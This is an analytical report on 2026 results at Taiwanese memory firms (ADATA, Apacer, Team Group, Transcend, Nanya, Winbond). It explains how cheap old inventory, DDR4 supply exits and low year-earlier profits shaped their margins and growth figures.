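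Let k be the mark-up over the current chip price and g the rise in the chip price since the firm bought its stock. The gross margin is then 1 − 1/((1 + k)(1 + g)). The formula does not include the price level, so when prices are steady, a module maker has the same margin whether its chips are expensive or cheap.

The last column shows why such a firm may have little cash after a record quarter. In the second quarter it sells chips that cost it 100 for 220, a gross profit of 120, but it must pay 200 to replace them, which leaves 20 in cash. The other 100 of profit is tied up in the more expensive replacement stock. The firm could take the whole profit in cash by not replacing the chips, but then it would have nothing to sell.

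ADATA's profit has fallen before when memory price rises eased. Taipei Times (2017) reported that ADATA's profit fell about 60% from the previous quarter in the second quarter of 2017, to NT$310 million, and its gross margin fell from 18.19% to 11.26%. Memory was still not cheap, but price rises had "subsided" because PC demand was seasonally slack.

The formula can also estimate how far prices had moved since ADATA bought its chips. If ADATA's margin when prices are steady is about 14%, as it was in early 2025, then a margin of 55.7% implies that market prices in the first quarter of 2026 were about 94% above what it had paid. That is very close to the quarter's rise in DRAM contract prices, though some of the match must be luck, because ADATA also sells NAND products and does not buy all its chips exactly one quarter ahead.

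On the same assumption, ADATA would have made a gross profit of about NT$3.7 billion on its first-quarter revenue without any inventory gain. It actually made NT$14.5 billion, so the gain was about NT$10.9 billion, or three-quarters of gross profit. This is probably an overestimate, because a module maker can also charge a bigger mark-up in a shortage, and the calculation includes that in the inventory gain.

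Companies further down the supply chain can also gain from old stock. The PC maker MSI had lower revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but its gross margin rose by 4.9 points to 16.0% and its net profit more than doubled. *微星第二季毛利率升至16％* (謝, 2026) attributes the gains to higher selling prices on machines built with parts bought earlier. The article is one writer's summary of a broker's report, so it is weak evidence, but it describes the same delay between buying and selling.

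### NT$40 billion of stock and a "new norm"

Taipei Times reported that ADATA held memory worth NT$40 billion in April and planned to raise that to NT$50 billion in June. The goods it sold in the first quarter had cost NT$11.6 billion, so the April stock would last about ten months at that rate.

Suppose the NT$40 billion of stock is worth what ADATA paid for it. If prices rise by 40%, the minimum ADATA expected for the second quarter, the company gains NT$16 billion before tax as it sells the stock. If prices stay flat, it earns only its ordinary mark-up. If they fall by 20%, it loses NT$8 billion, or NT$10 billion if the stock is NT$50 billion, which is about as much as it earned in the first quarter.

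ADATA had some protection against a fall in prices because it had bought part of its stock before the steepest rises. Chips bought at 60 and now priced at 100 lose money only if the price falls by more than 40%. But each new purchase at higher prices reduces that protection. ADATA used up about NT$22 billion of goods in the second quarter. To end June with NT$50 billion of stock, it would have had to buy about NT$32 billion more during the quarter. If it sold its oldest chips first, nearly two-thirds of the June stock would have been bought at second-quarter prices.

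Under accounting rules, a firm books the gain on cheaply bought inventory only when it sells the goods, but it has to write inventory down as soon as it expects to sell it for less than it paid. A module maker can therefore report a loss on modules it has not yet sold.

ADATA's chairman, Simon Chen (Chen Libai in some English reports), presented the results as the start of a lasting change. Chen spoke of "supply shortage becoming a new norm", or "a new normal of long-term, tight supply" in Mujtaba's machine translation, and pointed to chip makers cutting back DDR4 and to the shortage of HBM.

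Chen has an obvious interest in this view because ADATA holds ten months of stock. When customers expect higher prices, they order earlier and argue less about the price, which makes that stock more valuable. This interest doesn't prove Chen wrong, and ADATA's buying suggests that Chen meant it. In March, Chen had forecast a strong market for all of 2026 (Han, *Adata chairman expects NAND price surge in 2H26*), and contract prices did keep rising.

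Chen's outlook for 2027 is more open to dispute. In July Chen told 高 that the three largest chip makers had already sold their entire 2027 output and that HBM and AI servers would take nearly 70% of DRAM capacity. By August ADATA expected both DRAM and NAND prices to keep rising through the first half of 2027 (Han, 2026, *Adata sees memory uptrend extend into 1H27*). In its November forecast, TrendForce agreed about DRAM but not about NAND. SSDs made up 31.9% of ADATA's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so a good part of its inventory is probably NAND.

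### The second and third quarters

If the profit came largely from cheap stock, ADATA's gross margin should have fallen once price rises slowed and it had to sell chips bought at the new prices. It did fall, from 55.7% in the first quarter to 42.1% in the second. Revenue rose 46% over the same period, to NT$38.1 billion, but earnings per share rose only from NT$30.05 to NT$32.39.

鉅亨網's *威剛 3260*, a page of company data on a Taiwanese financial site, gives a third-quarter gross margin of 35.93% and earnings of NT$38.69 a share. *Adata revenue to dip slightly in 4Q26 as AI investment shifts overseas* (Han, 2026) reports that ADATA took in NT$134.37 billion in the first ten months of the year, including NT$17.06 billion in October. Subtracting October and the first half leaves about NT$53.0 billion for the third quarter. That equals ADATA's revenue for all of 2025, so Tech4Gamers' claim about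 the first quarter was roughly true by the third.

| NT$ billion, 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 26.1 | 38.1 | 53.0 |
| Cost of goods sold | 11.6 | 22.1 | 34.0 |
| Gross profit | 14.5 | 16.1 | 19.1 |
| Gross margin | 55.7% | 42.1% | 35.9% |
| Gross profit above a 14% margin | 10.9 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Operating profit | 12.3 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
| Net income for the parent's shareholders | 9.5 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
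| Earnings per share (NT$) | 30.05 | 32.39 | 38.69 |

The margin fell in the second quarter because the cost of goods sold nearly doubled, rising by NT$10.5 billion while revenue grew by NT$12.0 billion. Operating expenses also rose by about NT$1 billion, so operating profit grew only 4%. Shareholders' profit grew 9%, helped by items outside the memory business or by a lower tax bill. Earnings per share grew slightly less, by 8%, because there were slightly more shares.

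ADATA did not explain the lower margin in its July announcement. It credited the record profit to buying aggressively and managing its stock, as DIGITIMES's *Adata profit surges tenfold on memory shortages and AI demand* (2026) also reported. The most likely reason for the lower margin is that ADATA paid more for chips. TechNews's *南亞科 Q2 毛利率衝上 79.5%「超過台積電」！總座李培瑛正向看韓廠大擴產* (2026) reports that the chip maker Nanya, whose costs do not rise with the price of memory, raised its gross margin to 79.5% in the same quarter. A shift towards large customers who pay less could also have lowered ADATA's margin, and the company mentioned growing business with industrial and enterprise buyers, but only an enormous shift could have lowered the margin by nearly 14 points in three months.

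The row for gross profit above a 14% margin roughly measures the inventory gain. It stayed between NT$10.7 billion and NT$11.6 billion all year, much as the gain in the invented example stayed at 100 for two quarters. Nearly all the growth in ADATA's gross profit after March came from earning an ordinary margin on much larger sales.

The third quarter fits the simple model less well. TrendForce put the quarter's rise in conventional DRAM contract prices at 13–18%. If ADATA's chips were one quarter old, its margin should have been about 26%, ten points below what it reported. Much of its stock may have been older and cheaper than that, or its prices may have risen faster than TrendForce's average. In July Chen said that chip makers had announced third-quarter increases of 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND (高, 2026, *威剛上半年營收642億元超越去年全年 連4個月創單月歷史新高*). Those increases would bring the expected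 margin to about 33% and account for about 30 points of the 39% growth in revenue. Higher volume could explain the rest.

These profits can shrink quickly. At Transcend, another Taiwanese module maker, third-quarter revenue fell 14.6% from the second quarter and net profit fell 41.8%, to NT$6.92 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *記憶體缺貨潮未解！「這大廠」前3季EPS賺62.7元創高 第四季供需成焦點* (2026). By those figures, operating profit fell from about 75% of revenue to 52%. A module maker would struggle to reach a 75% margin unless its chips were very cheap, so Transcend had probably relied on old stock more than ADATA had.

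ADATA earned a third more in the third quarter than in the first, but its year-on-year profit growth also fell, from 1,711% to 616%. Prices were already climbing by the third quarter of 2025, so the year-earlier profit used for comparison was higher. Net income over the nine months was NT$33.65 billion, more than in the previous 25 years combined, according to 三立新聞網's *25年來最猛獲利！威剛前三季賺336億 EPS首飆破百元大關* (2026).

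CNA's *威剛上半年每股純益62.46元 擬配息18元* (2026) reported that ADATA declared a dividend of NT$18 a share for the first half, out of earnings of NT$62.46 a share. It was ADATA's first half-year dividend. The company kept the remaining 71% and was still adding to its inventory. In September, Han's *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue* (2026) described the module makers as building inventory for 2027. ADATA had also begun signing supply contracts for that year, which secure chips but may oblige it to keep buying if demand weakens.

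Monthly revenue peaked at a record NT$18.93 billion in August, according to 三立新聞網's *「這檔」8月營收189.3億！連6月破紀錄 前8月狂殺衝破千億大關* (2026), then dropped to about NT$15.7 billion in September. Revenue rose in October, but Han reported that customers' year-end inventory adjustments would probably leave fourth-quarter revenue below the third quarter's.

If prices levelled off and ADATA's gross margin went back to 14%, third-quarter revenue would yield a gross profit of about NT$7.4 billion. Running costs of NT$3.7 billion would reduce that to an operating profit of about NT$3.7 billion. That is one-fourth of what ADATA made in the third quarter, but almost nine times what it made in early 2025. This estimate assumes that customers would keep buying as much at these prices.

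Investors seem to expect lower profits too. On 3 December ADATA's shares traded at NT$282, down from a high of NT$525 within the past year. That price was only 2.5 times the earnings of the last four quarters, but about nine times a year's earnings at the lower profit just estimated, after tax.

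## Apacer and Team Group: smaller module makers

Apacer and Team Group run the same kind of business as ADATA on a smaller scale. In the first quarter of 2026, Apacer had revenue of NT$7.04 billion, about a quarter of ADATA's, and Team Group had NT$9.05 billion, about a third. Each firm made more than twice as much profit in that quarter as in all of 2025.

TEAMGROUP (2026) published its quarterly accounts on 28 April. That month, both firms also had to disclose recent profits under a Taiwan Stock Exchange rule that applies when trading in a company's shares becomes unusual. Their filings, Apacer's *Announcement of material financial and business information* (2026) and TEAMGROUP's *Announcement due to the company's securities reaching the standard for public disclosure* (2026), also give profits for March alone. Han's *Memory module maker Apacer beats full-year 2025 profit in first quarter*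 gives Apacer's gross profit, and Han and Hsiao's *Memory makers Team Group and Apacer post record profits* gives the 2025 totals.

| NT$ million | Apacer | Team Group |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q1 2026 | 7,042 | 9,045 |
| Gross profit | 3,470 | 3,438 |
| Gross margin | 49% | 38% |
| Profit before tax | 2,329 | 2,865 |
| Net profit | 1,862 | 2,294 |
| Earnings per share (NT$) | 14.54 | 27.00 |
| Revenue, all of 2025 | 11,124 | 20,428 |
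| Net profit, all of 2025 | 860 | 1,110 |
| Q1 2026 net profit compared with all of 2025 | 117% higher | 107% higher |

As with ADATA, the late-April claim that Apacer and Team Group made more in three months than in all of 2025 is correct for profit but not for revenue. Apacer's first-quarter revenue was 63% of its 2025 total, and Team Group's was 44%.

Apacer and Team Group made almost the same gross profit, but Team Group earned over NT$500 million more before tax. Apacer's running costs and other items came to NT$1.14 billion, twice as much as Team Group's, although Apacer is the smaller firm.

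### Selling early and selling late

Memory prices rose sharply in the last quarter of 2025. Team Group's revenue grew 52% from the previous quarter, while Apacer's fell 2.7%, a drop Han and Hsiao attribute to a "cautious sales approach". If both firms' prices rose 45–50%, as DRAM contract prices did, Apacer shipped about a third less memory than in the previous quarter and Team Group shipped about the same amount.

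The pattern reversed in the first quarter of 2026, when Apacer's revenue grew 124% and Team Group's grew 42%. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93–98%, so by the same rough method, Apacer shipped about 15% more than in the previous quarter and Team Group about 25% less. Both firms also sell NAND products, and module prices don't follow contract prices exactly, but these factors can't explain all of such a large difference between the firms.

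Waiting to sell modules was very profitable. Suppose a firm can sell a module for 100 in the fourth quarter, and the chips in it cost 75. If the firm sells then, it earns 25. If it waits until prices have risen 95%, it sells the module for 195 and earns 120. It would have sold at a loss only if the price had fallen by more than a quarter. Apacer's net profit rose to 4.5 times its fourth-quarter level, and Team Group's rose to 2.8 times.

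Team Group's profit in January 2026 was more than 50 times that of January 2025, according to Han's *Team Group posts 50x profit surge in January*. Shipments then dipped in February because of the Lunar New Year holidays. In 2025 the holidays fell in late January, so the profit comparison is between a full working month and a shortened one. The January 2025 profit was also very small. Team Group earned about NT$1.37 billion in January and February 2026 together, so unless it lost money in February, it can't have earned more than about NT$27 million in January 2025.

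Team Group's March revenue was NT$4.92 billion, more than in January and February combined, but its profit before tax fell from 41% of revenue in those two months to 24% in March. Apacer's stayed at 33% throughout. Team Group may have been running out of cheap chips by March, or it may have sold more to large customers at lower prices. The March figures are the company's own and its accountants had not reviewed them separately, so they may also include some costs for the whole quarter.

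### What a small base does to a growth figure

As at ADATA, profit grew much faster than revenue because margins were so thin a year earlier. Apacer's revenue was 3.4 times as large as a year earlier and its net margin 5.8 times as large, so its profit was 20 times as large. Team Group's revenue was only 1.7 times as large, but its profit was 27 times as large because its net margin rose from 1.6% to 25.4%, almost the same as Apacer's.

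The effect was far stronger in the second quarter. *Team Group 2Q26 profit surges more than 200-fold* (Han, 2026) reported the largest profit multiple of any Taiwanese firm covered here. The year-earlier profit can be calculated from figures already given. Team Group earned NT$3,319 million in the four quarters to March 2026, including NT$2,294 million in the last, so it earned NT$1,025 million in the second, third and fourth quarters of 2025 combined. It earned NT$815 million in the fourth quarter, 307.5% more than in the third, so it earned NT$200 million in the third. That leaves about NT$10 million for the second quarter of 2025, on revenue of about NT$4.6 billion.

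The table compares each firm's profit in the first quarter of 2026 with its profit in each quarter of 2025.

| Compared with | Team Group's profit then (NT$ million) | Q1 2026 profit as a multiple | Apacer's profit then (NT$ million) | Q1 2026 profit as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 85 | 27 | 93 | 20 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | about 230 | 130 | 14 |
| Q3 2025 | 200 | 11 | 219 | 8 |
| Q4 2025 | 815 | 2.8 | 417 | 4.5 |

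Team Group kept about 0.2% of its revenue as profit in the second quarter of 2025. If it had kept 0.3%, its 200-fold rise in profit would have been about 145-fold, and if it had made a small loss, the multiple would have been meaningless.

The 200-fold figure implies a profit of at least about NT$2 billion, but the first quarter's NT$2.29 billion was already about 230 times the same base, so the figure does not show that business improved from the first quarter to the second. Similar caution applies to China's listed module makers. Hsiao (2026), in *China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades*, reported that profit over the first nine months of 2026 had grown more than 300-fold at the top end, while several of the largest firms' profits fell sharply from the second quarter to the third.

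### Why Transcend's margin was so high

Transcend earned far more on each sale than the other Taiwanese module makers. Its *Announcement of Board of Directors' Resolution to Approve First Quarter 2026* (2026) gives revenue of NT$13.63 billion, gross profit of NT$10.41 billion and net profit of NT$8.12 billion. Han's *Transcend 1Q26 profit jumps 20-fold as gross margin hits 76%* compared the gross margin, 76.39%, to those of the big international chip makers. Transcend took in about NT$424 for every NT$100 its goods cost, while ADATA took in NT$226, Apacer NT$197 and Team Group NT$161.

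Old stock is the most likely explanation. DIGITIMES reported that suppliers had drastically cut Transcend's chip allocations for the fourth quarter of 2025, and that Transcend told customers no new chips had arrived since October. A module maker in that position has to sell chips it already owns. Its average cost stays low because it isn't adding expensive new chips, so a supply cut can raise its margin for a while.

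Transcend's 76% gross margin is consistent with this. If its margin is 30% when prices are steady, which is high for a module maker, prices would have had to almost triple between when it bought its chips and when it sold them. DRAM contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 were about 2.9 times their level in the third quarter of 2025, so this estimate suggests Transcend was selling chips about two quarters old. If its ordinary margin is below 30%, the chips were older or bought at even lower prices.

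Some of Transcend's products had also become very scarce. Borecraft's *Transcend chair says memory shortage runs into 2028*, a blog post, reports that in 2025 Transcend made a final large purchase of industrial MLC flash from Samsung and SanDisk, which was meant to cover demand until the end of 2026. Manufacturers are abandoning MLC, which stores two bits per cell, and Borecraft cites a TrendForce estimate that capacity would fall 41.7% in 2026. The post also says that Transcend had qualified to supply Chinese cloud companies. This is thin evidence about Transcend's customers, and the post gives no sales figures for either claim.

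Industrial customers probably helped Transcend too, since they often need an exact part for years and can't easily switch. But Apacer also concentrates on industrial buyers, and its gross margin in 2025 was 20.7%. If Apacer's ordinary margin is 20%, its first-quarter margin implies that prices had risen 58% since it bought its chips. If Transcend's chips were no older than Apacer's, it would have needed an ordinary margin of about 63% to reach 76%.

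Later results support the explanation based on old stock. The table's second-quarter revenue and net profit come from Han (2026), *Transcend posts record NT$11.9 billion profit in 2Q26*, while its operating profit is calculated from the third-quarter decline that 三立新聞網 reported.

| Transcend, NT$ billion, 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.63 | 18.82 | 16.07 |
| Cost of goods and running costs | 3.84 | 4.7 | 7.66 |
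| Operating profit | 9.79 | 14.1 | 8.41 |
| Operating margin | 72% | 75% | 52% |
| Net profit | 8.12 | 11.9 | 6.92 |

Transcend's costs rose by more than 60% in the third quarter while its revenue fell 15%. Prices were still rising, so Transcend must have shipped less memory, and its cost per unit of memory roughly doubled. Replacing old chips with new ones could have caused that in three months, which a change in customers could not easily have done. Transcend's chairman, Peter Shu, said in April that suppliers were charging 40–50% more for DDR5 in the second quarter than in the first, according to a Liberty Times report relayed by TrendForce.

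Transcend's sales began to weaken before its quarterly profit did. Monthly revenue peaked at NT$7.45 billion in April and fell to NT$5.07 billion in June, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Transcend*. Revenue recovered in September, helped by orders for industrial PCs and networking equipment, and was NT$5.03 billion in October. In June, DIGITIMES's *Transcend says Samsung DDR4 supply secured through 2027 as memory prices rise* reported that the company had secured further supply, but those chips will not necessarily be cheap.

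### Stock, debt and the risk of lower prices

Apacer's profit kept growing quickly in the second quarter, rising 45.7% from the first, to NT$2.7 billion. *Apacer 2Q26 profit tops full-year record on memory shortage* (Han, 2026) noted that this was more than in any full year before 2026. CNA's *創見第2季獲利創新高每股賺27.7元 宇瞻20.93元* (2026) put earnings at NT$20.93 a share. Transcend's profit grew at about the same rate, while ADATA's grew only 9%. Apacer's caution in late 2025 may have made its cheap chips last longer than ADATA's.

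Apacer also added to its inventory in the first quarter, according to Han, so it was restocking at much higher prices. The amount it held matters less than how long the stock would last and what the chips cost. The goods Apacer sold in the first quarter had cost it NT$3.57 billion. If it held three months' supply at that cost and had to sell it for 20% less than it paid, it would lose about NT$0.7 billion, or 31% of its first-quarter profit before tax. Under the same assumptions, Team Group would lose NT$1.1 billion, or 39%. Holding six months' supply would double both losses, and restocking at second-quarter prices would increase them further.

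Team Group has less room for such a loss because it relies more on borrowed money and unpaid bills. At the end of March it had assets of NT$21.9 billion and liabilities of NT$14.8 billion, which left NT$7.1 billion of shareholders' equity. Its filing does not list inventory separately. If half of its assets were memory, it would hold almost NT$11 billion of inventory, about six months' supply at the first quarter's rate. Selling that inventory for 20% less than it cost would wipe out nearly a third of the equity. Transcend had NT$26.2 billion of equity and only NT$11.0 billion of liabilities. If everything each firm owned lost 10% of its value, Team Group's equity would fall by 31% and Transcend's by 14%.

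In August Team Group predicted a DRAM shortage through 2027. In July Apacer's chief executive, C.K. Chang, expected prices to rise more slowly in the second half of 2026 while DRAM remained very short, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Apacer*. Chang had also predicted in July 2024 that price rises would ease later that year, and in February 2025 that there would be a recovery by the second quarter. Apacer's revenue grew 44% in that quarter.

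Chang also warned that DRAM supply could fall 70% in 2027. This presumably refers to the chips that module makers will be able to buy, since the industry's total output is growing. If Chang is right, a firm that keeps its stock low to protect itself from falling prices could run out of products to sell. Apacer's sales in September were still up from both August and a year earlier.

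## Nanya: profits from older kinds of DRAM

Nanya Technology makes its own DRAM, so rising chip prices do not push up its costs as they do at ADATA or Apacer. Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026), which relays TrendForce's ranking for the first quarter of 2026, lists Nanya fourth with 1.6% of global DRAM revenue. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had about 90% between them. Only about a tenth of Nanya's revenue came from DDR5. Most of the rest came from DDR4, its low-power version LPDDR4, and the even older DDR3.

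### How the large makers left DDR4

A circuit board designed for DDR4 cannot take DDR5 chips, so a company that makes televisions, routers or factory controllers has to redesign and retest its product before it can switch. Demand for DDR4 therefore falls slowly. Supply was due to fall much faster, because the three largest memory makers wanted to use their production lines for HBM and DDR5. TrendForce's *DDR4 Exit Timeline Unfolds for Top Memory Makers* (July 2025) relayed a Commercial Times report on their plans to stop making DDR4.

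| Maker | Plan as of July 2025 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Last orders in June 2025, last shipments in mid-December | Some production extended to the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix | Last orders in October 2025, last shipments in April 2026 | Production extended into 2026 |
| Micron | Notice to customers in June 2025, last shipments in early 2026 | No extension |

Reports conflict on whether Samsung delayed its exit from DDR4. SemiMedia's *Samsung delays DDR4 1z phase-out to 2026 amid surging demand* (2025) reported in August that the company would keep one DDR4 process running for an extra year, while it was behind its rivals in getting HBM certified. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to delay its planned DDR4 end-of-life* relayed a DIGITIMES report that a large customer had signed a long contract it could not cancel. TrendForce, however, held that Samsung was keeping to its original plan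 and that DDR4 supply would drop sharply in 2026. Both accounts could be roughly right, since Tom's Hardware adds that the extra chips were for server customers, which means television makers would have got none of them.

The SK hynix extension reported by the technology site Mashdigi may not have been much of a delay, because the original plan already ran to April 2026.

Prices rose immediately. For the third quarter of 2025, TrendForce expected contract prices of DDR4 for consumer devices to rise 40–45%, compared with 10–15% for conventional DRAM as a whole. TrendForce reported that SK hynix called this "a short-term demand surge driven by supply concerns", and analysts noted that during the switch from DDR2 to DDR3, the older type was more expensive for only about four months. This shortage lasted much longer. DDR4 contract prices were still rising in July 2026, lifting Nanya's revenue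 49% in a single month, according to *Nanya Technology July revenue hits record as DDR4 contract prices surge* (Han, 2026).

Nanya had little reason to hurry to follow the large makers into DDR5. TrendForce's *DDR4 Shortage Reportedly Limits Nanya Tech's DDR5 Shift* (2026) reported in May that the DDR4 shortage was holding back the move. Lee Pei-ing, Nanya's president, said that margins on all types of ordinary DRAM were by then higher than on HBM.

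### A quarter of higher prices and lower volume

Nanya Technology (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of NT$49.1 billion, up 63.1% from the previous quarter, and net income of NT$26.1 billion. Its average selling price rose by more than 70%, while bit shipments fell by a mid-single-digit percentage. For example, a 72% rise in price and a 5% fall in shipments would multiply revenue by 1.72 × 0.95 = 1.63, which matches the reported growth.

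The table's fourth-quarter revenue and gross profit come from Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), and its operating profit comes from DIGITIMES. The two rows of costs are differences between these figures.

| NT$ billion | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.09 | 49.09 | +18.99 |
| Cost of goods sold | 15.34 | 15.77 | +0.44 |
| Gross profit | 14.76 | 33.32 | +18.56 |
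| Gross margin | 49.0% | 67.9% | +18.9 points |
| Running costs | 2.98 | 3.21 | +0.23 |
| Operating profit | 11.78 | 30.11 | +18.33 |
| Net income | 11.08 | 26.06 | +14.98 |

About NT$97 of each extra NT$100 in Nanya's revenue became operating profit. ADATA's cost of goods sold rose by NT$3.4 billion over the same three months, although its revenue grew by only NT$10.3 billion.

Nanya's cost per bit rose by about 8% as it sold 5% fewer bits, which kept the gross margin a little below the 70% that constant unit costs would have produced. According to TrendForce's ranking, Nanya also reduced its inventory substantially during the quarter, so its factory was presumably producing fewer bits than the company sold, even though shipments fell.

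Nanya's prices rose by just over 70%, well below the 93–98% that TrendForce measured for conventional DRAM contracts, probably because of long-term agreements. In October Lee said that some of Nanya's older agreements had run until June, according to 林 (2026), in *南亞科：Q4毛利率還會再成長 策略夥伴洽談入股搶產能*. If prices stayed fixed on part of Nanya's sales and rose 95% on the rest, the fixed part made up roughly a quarter of sales. Nanya therefore grew more slowly than the DRAM industry that quarter, and its market share fell from 1.8% to 1.6%.

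Nanya's net income in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly four times its net income for all of 2025, which was NT$6.60 billion according to TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Posts Record Q4 EPS* (2026). Its revenue for the quarter was NT$49.1 billion, or 74% of the 2025 total of NT$66.6 billion.

The profit comparison sets a low bar, though, because Nanya lost money in the first half of 2025. Taipei Times reported a second-quarter loss of NT$4.1 billion and a gross margin of minus 20.6%, meaning that the chips sold for less than they cost to make. Nanya then earned NT$1.56 billion in the third quarter, its first quarterly profit in about three years, and NT$11.08 billion in the fourth, more than its profit for all of 2025. Profit in the first quarter of 2026 was still about twice the NT$12.6 billion that Nanya earned in those two quarters combined.

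The losses also make the growth rate in some reports misleading. TrendForce, citing the Liberty Times, reported that net profit rose 1,442.8% year on year. The 2025 total and the other three quarters imply a loss of about NT$1.94 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Going from that loss to a profit of NT$26.06 billion is a change of NT$28.0 billion, or about 1,443% of the loss. The percentage therefore has a different meaning from ADATA's 1,711%. If Nanya had lost half as much in early 2025, the same method would have given a rise of almost 2,800%.

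### Why four customers bought a tenth of Nanya

On 8 April Nanya completed a NT$78.72 billion (about $2.5 billion) private placement, a sale of new shares to chosen investors. Four customers, Kioxia, Solidigm, SanDisk and Cisco, bought 351.6 million shares at NT$223.9 each and together held 10.19% of the company afterward. Evertiq's *Kioxia, Solidigm and SanDisk invests in Nanya Technology* (2026) gives the exact amounts for the first three, and TrendForce's *NAND Leaders Bet on Taiwan's DRAM Maker* (2026) reports Cisco's share purchase.

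| Investor | Main business | Shares (million) | Paid (NT$ billion) | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | NAND flash and SSDs | 138.7 | 31.1 | 4.0% |
| Cisco | Networking equipment | 71.5 | 16.0 | 2.1% |
| Solidigm (SK hynix) | SSDs | 71.4 | 16.0 | 2.1% |
| Kioxia | NAND flash and SSDs | 70.0 | 15.7 | 2.0% |

Many SSDs need some DRAM to handle data moving in and out of the NAND, but Kioxia and SanDisk make no DRAM. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, reported that Kioxia's usual suppliers had been short of DRAM since the autumn of 2025 and that the company had to buy some on the spot market at high prices. A shortage of DRAM can prevent a NAND maker from finishing its drives even when it has plenty of NAND.

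Kioxia's deal came with a long-term agreement for Nanya to supply it with DRAM. SanDisk got one too, according to IBS Electronics' *Nanya Raises About $2.5 Billion in Strategic Funding* (2026), though this is a chip distributor's summary and weaker evidence. Nanya mentioned only "a stable supply of a diverse range of DRAM products" for the four companies as a group.

The customers could have signed supply contracts without buying shares, but their investment helps to build the capacity they want to buy from. Nanya said it would spend the proceeds on developing advanced chips and expanding production. The shares also offset part of the cost of expensive memory. If a customer owns 4% of Nanya and buys 4% of its output, it gets back as a shareholder roughly what a price rise costs it as a buyer, before tax. If it buys more than 4%, the shares offset a smaller part of the increase. When prices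 fall, its chips become cheaper but its shares lose value.

Solidigm differs from the other investors because its parent, SK hynix, is the world's second-largest DRAM maker. Focus Taiwan's *SK Hynix, 3 other tech giants to take stakes in Nanya Technology* (2026) quotes Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, who expected SK hynix to draw on Nanya's technology for HBM. That seems unlikely, because SK hynix was already a leading HBM maker and Nanya mostly sold older DRAM. A simpler explanation is that SK hynix was giving up DDR4 and had more profitable uses for its own wafers than supplying its subsidiary.

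On 25 March, Nanya announced a price only 1.15% below that day's close, though about 15% below the recent average. The shares opened 10% higher the next morning, the daily limit on Taiwan's exchange, as Hung and Lee reported for Reuters. The purchase soon looked cheap, as Nanya earned NT$25.40 a share in the third quarter alone, or 11% of what the investors had paid.

### Winbond, a similar case with a wider range

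Winbond, another Taiwanese chip maker, also sells DDR4 and LPDDR4, but DRAM brought in less than half of its first-quarter revenue. Flash memory made up 32% and logic chips 21%. Winbond (2026) reported revenue of NT$38.3 billion, a gross margin of 53.4% and net income of NT$10.1 billion. That net income exceeded the NT$3.96 billion it earned in all of 2025, but late-April articles about firms that had beaten their 2025 profit left Winbond out, probably because it did not publish its results until 5 May.

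Winbond's logic chips explain some of the gap between its margin and Nanya's, but probably not all of it. If the logic chips had earned no gross profit, Winbond's memory margin would have been 67.6%, about the same as Nanya's. Any profit on logic would make the memory margin lower than that. Unlike Nanya, Winbond shipped more DRAM than in the previous quarter, and its DRAM revenue rose 91.4%.

Its profit more than doubled again in the second quarter, to NT$24.3 billion. Winbond said the average price in its DRAM division had roughly doubled in three months, partly because higher-value products made up more of its sales. Its gross margin passed 70% in the third quarter, according to *Winbond profit surges 12-fold in 3Q26 as gross margin tops 70%* (Han, 2026).

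### Nanya's results since March

三立新聞網's *快訊／南亞科法說 Ｑ3營收驚人數字曝* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of NT$133.6 billion, twice Nanya's revenue for all of 2025. Net profit was NT$87.6 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *DRAM漲幅破20%！「這記憶體大廠」Q3財報亮眼 目標價直奔800元*. The second-quarter profit in the table is a rough estimate from earnings per share. Nanya's price index is its revenue growth divided by the approximate change in shipments. The last row is the index of conventional DRAM contract prices given earlier.

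| 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (NT$ billion) | 49.1 | 82.5 | 133.6 |
| Cost of goods sold (NT$ billion) | 15.8 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| Gross margin | 67.9% | 79.5% | 85.7% |
| Net income (NT$ billion) | 26.1 | about 50 | 87.6 |
| Nanya's average price (Q3 2025 = 100) | 245 | 411 | 701 |
| Contract price (Q3 2025 = 100) | 288 | 463 | 535 |

Nanya's prices trailed the market in the first half of the year and overtook it in the third quarter. Lee attributed the jump to agreements that expired in June, which let new contract prices apply from July. Catching up explains only part of the jump, because Nanya's index rose well above the market's. DDR4 prices probably rose faster than the average, and TrendForce's third-quarter estimate may have been too low. By then Nanya had about 2.1% of the world's $192.6 billion in DRAM revenue.

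Shipments were flat in the second quarter, as TechNews reported, and fell by a mid-single-digit percentage in the third. Nearly all of Nanya's growth since the end of 2025 has therefore come from higher prices.

That growth slowed in October. Han (2026), in *Nanya Technology's October revenue hits record high for 12th consecutive month*, reported revenue of NT$46.5 billion, only 3.07% more than in September, with prices up and shipments down. In July, the first month of the previous quarter's contracts, revenue had jumped 49%. If Nanya's prices rose 10–15%, as TrendForce forecast for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter, October shipments were 5–9% below the third-quarter average. Lee still expected prices and gross margin to rise in the fourth quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nanya Technology expects DRAM prices, margins to rise in Q4* (2026).

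AI had also become a direct source of sales. By October, sales for AI servers, networking, storage and system management made up more than 20% of revenue.

### The new factory

Nanya cannot ship much more until its new factory, Fab 5A, starts production. In January DIGITIMES reported that new capacity would come online gradually in the first half of 2027. In April Nanya planned to start installing equipment in the first quarter of 2027, and in October Lee expected the factory to contribute only from the end of 2027. 三立新聞網's *南亞科擴大資本支出 未來月產能5萬片* gives a target of 30,000 wafers a month in 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, up from an earlier maximum of about 45,000.

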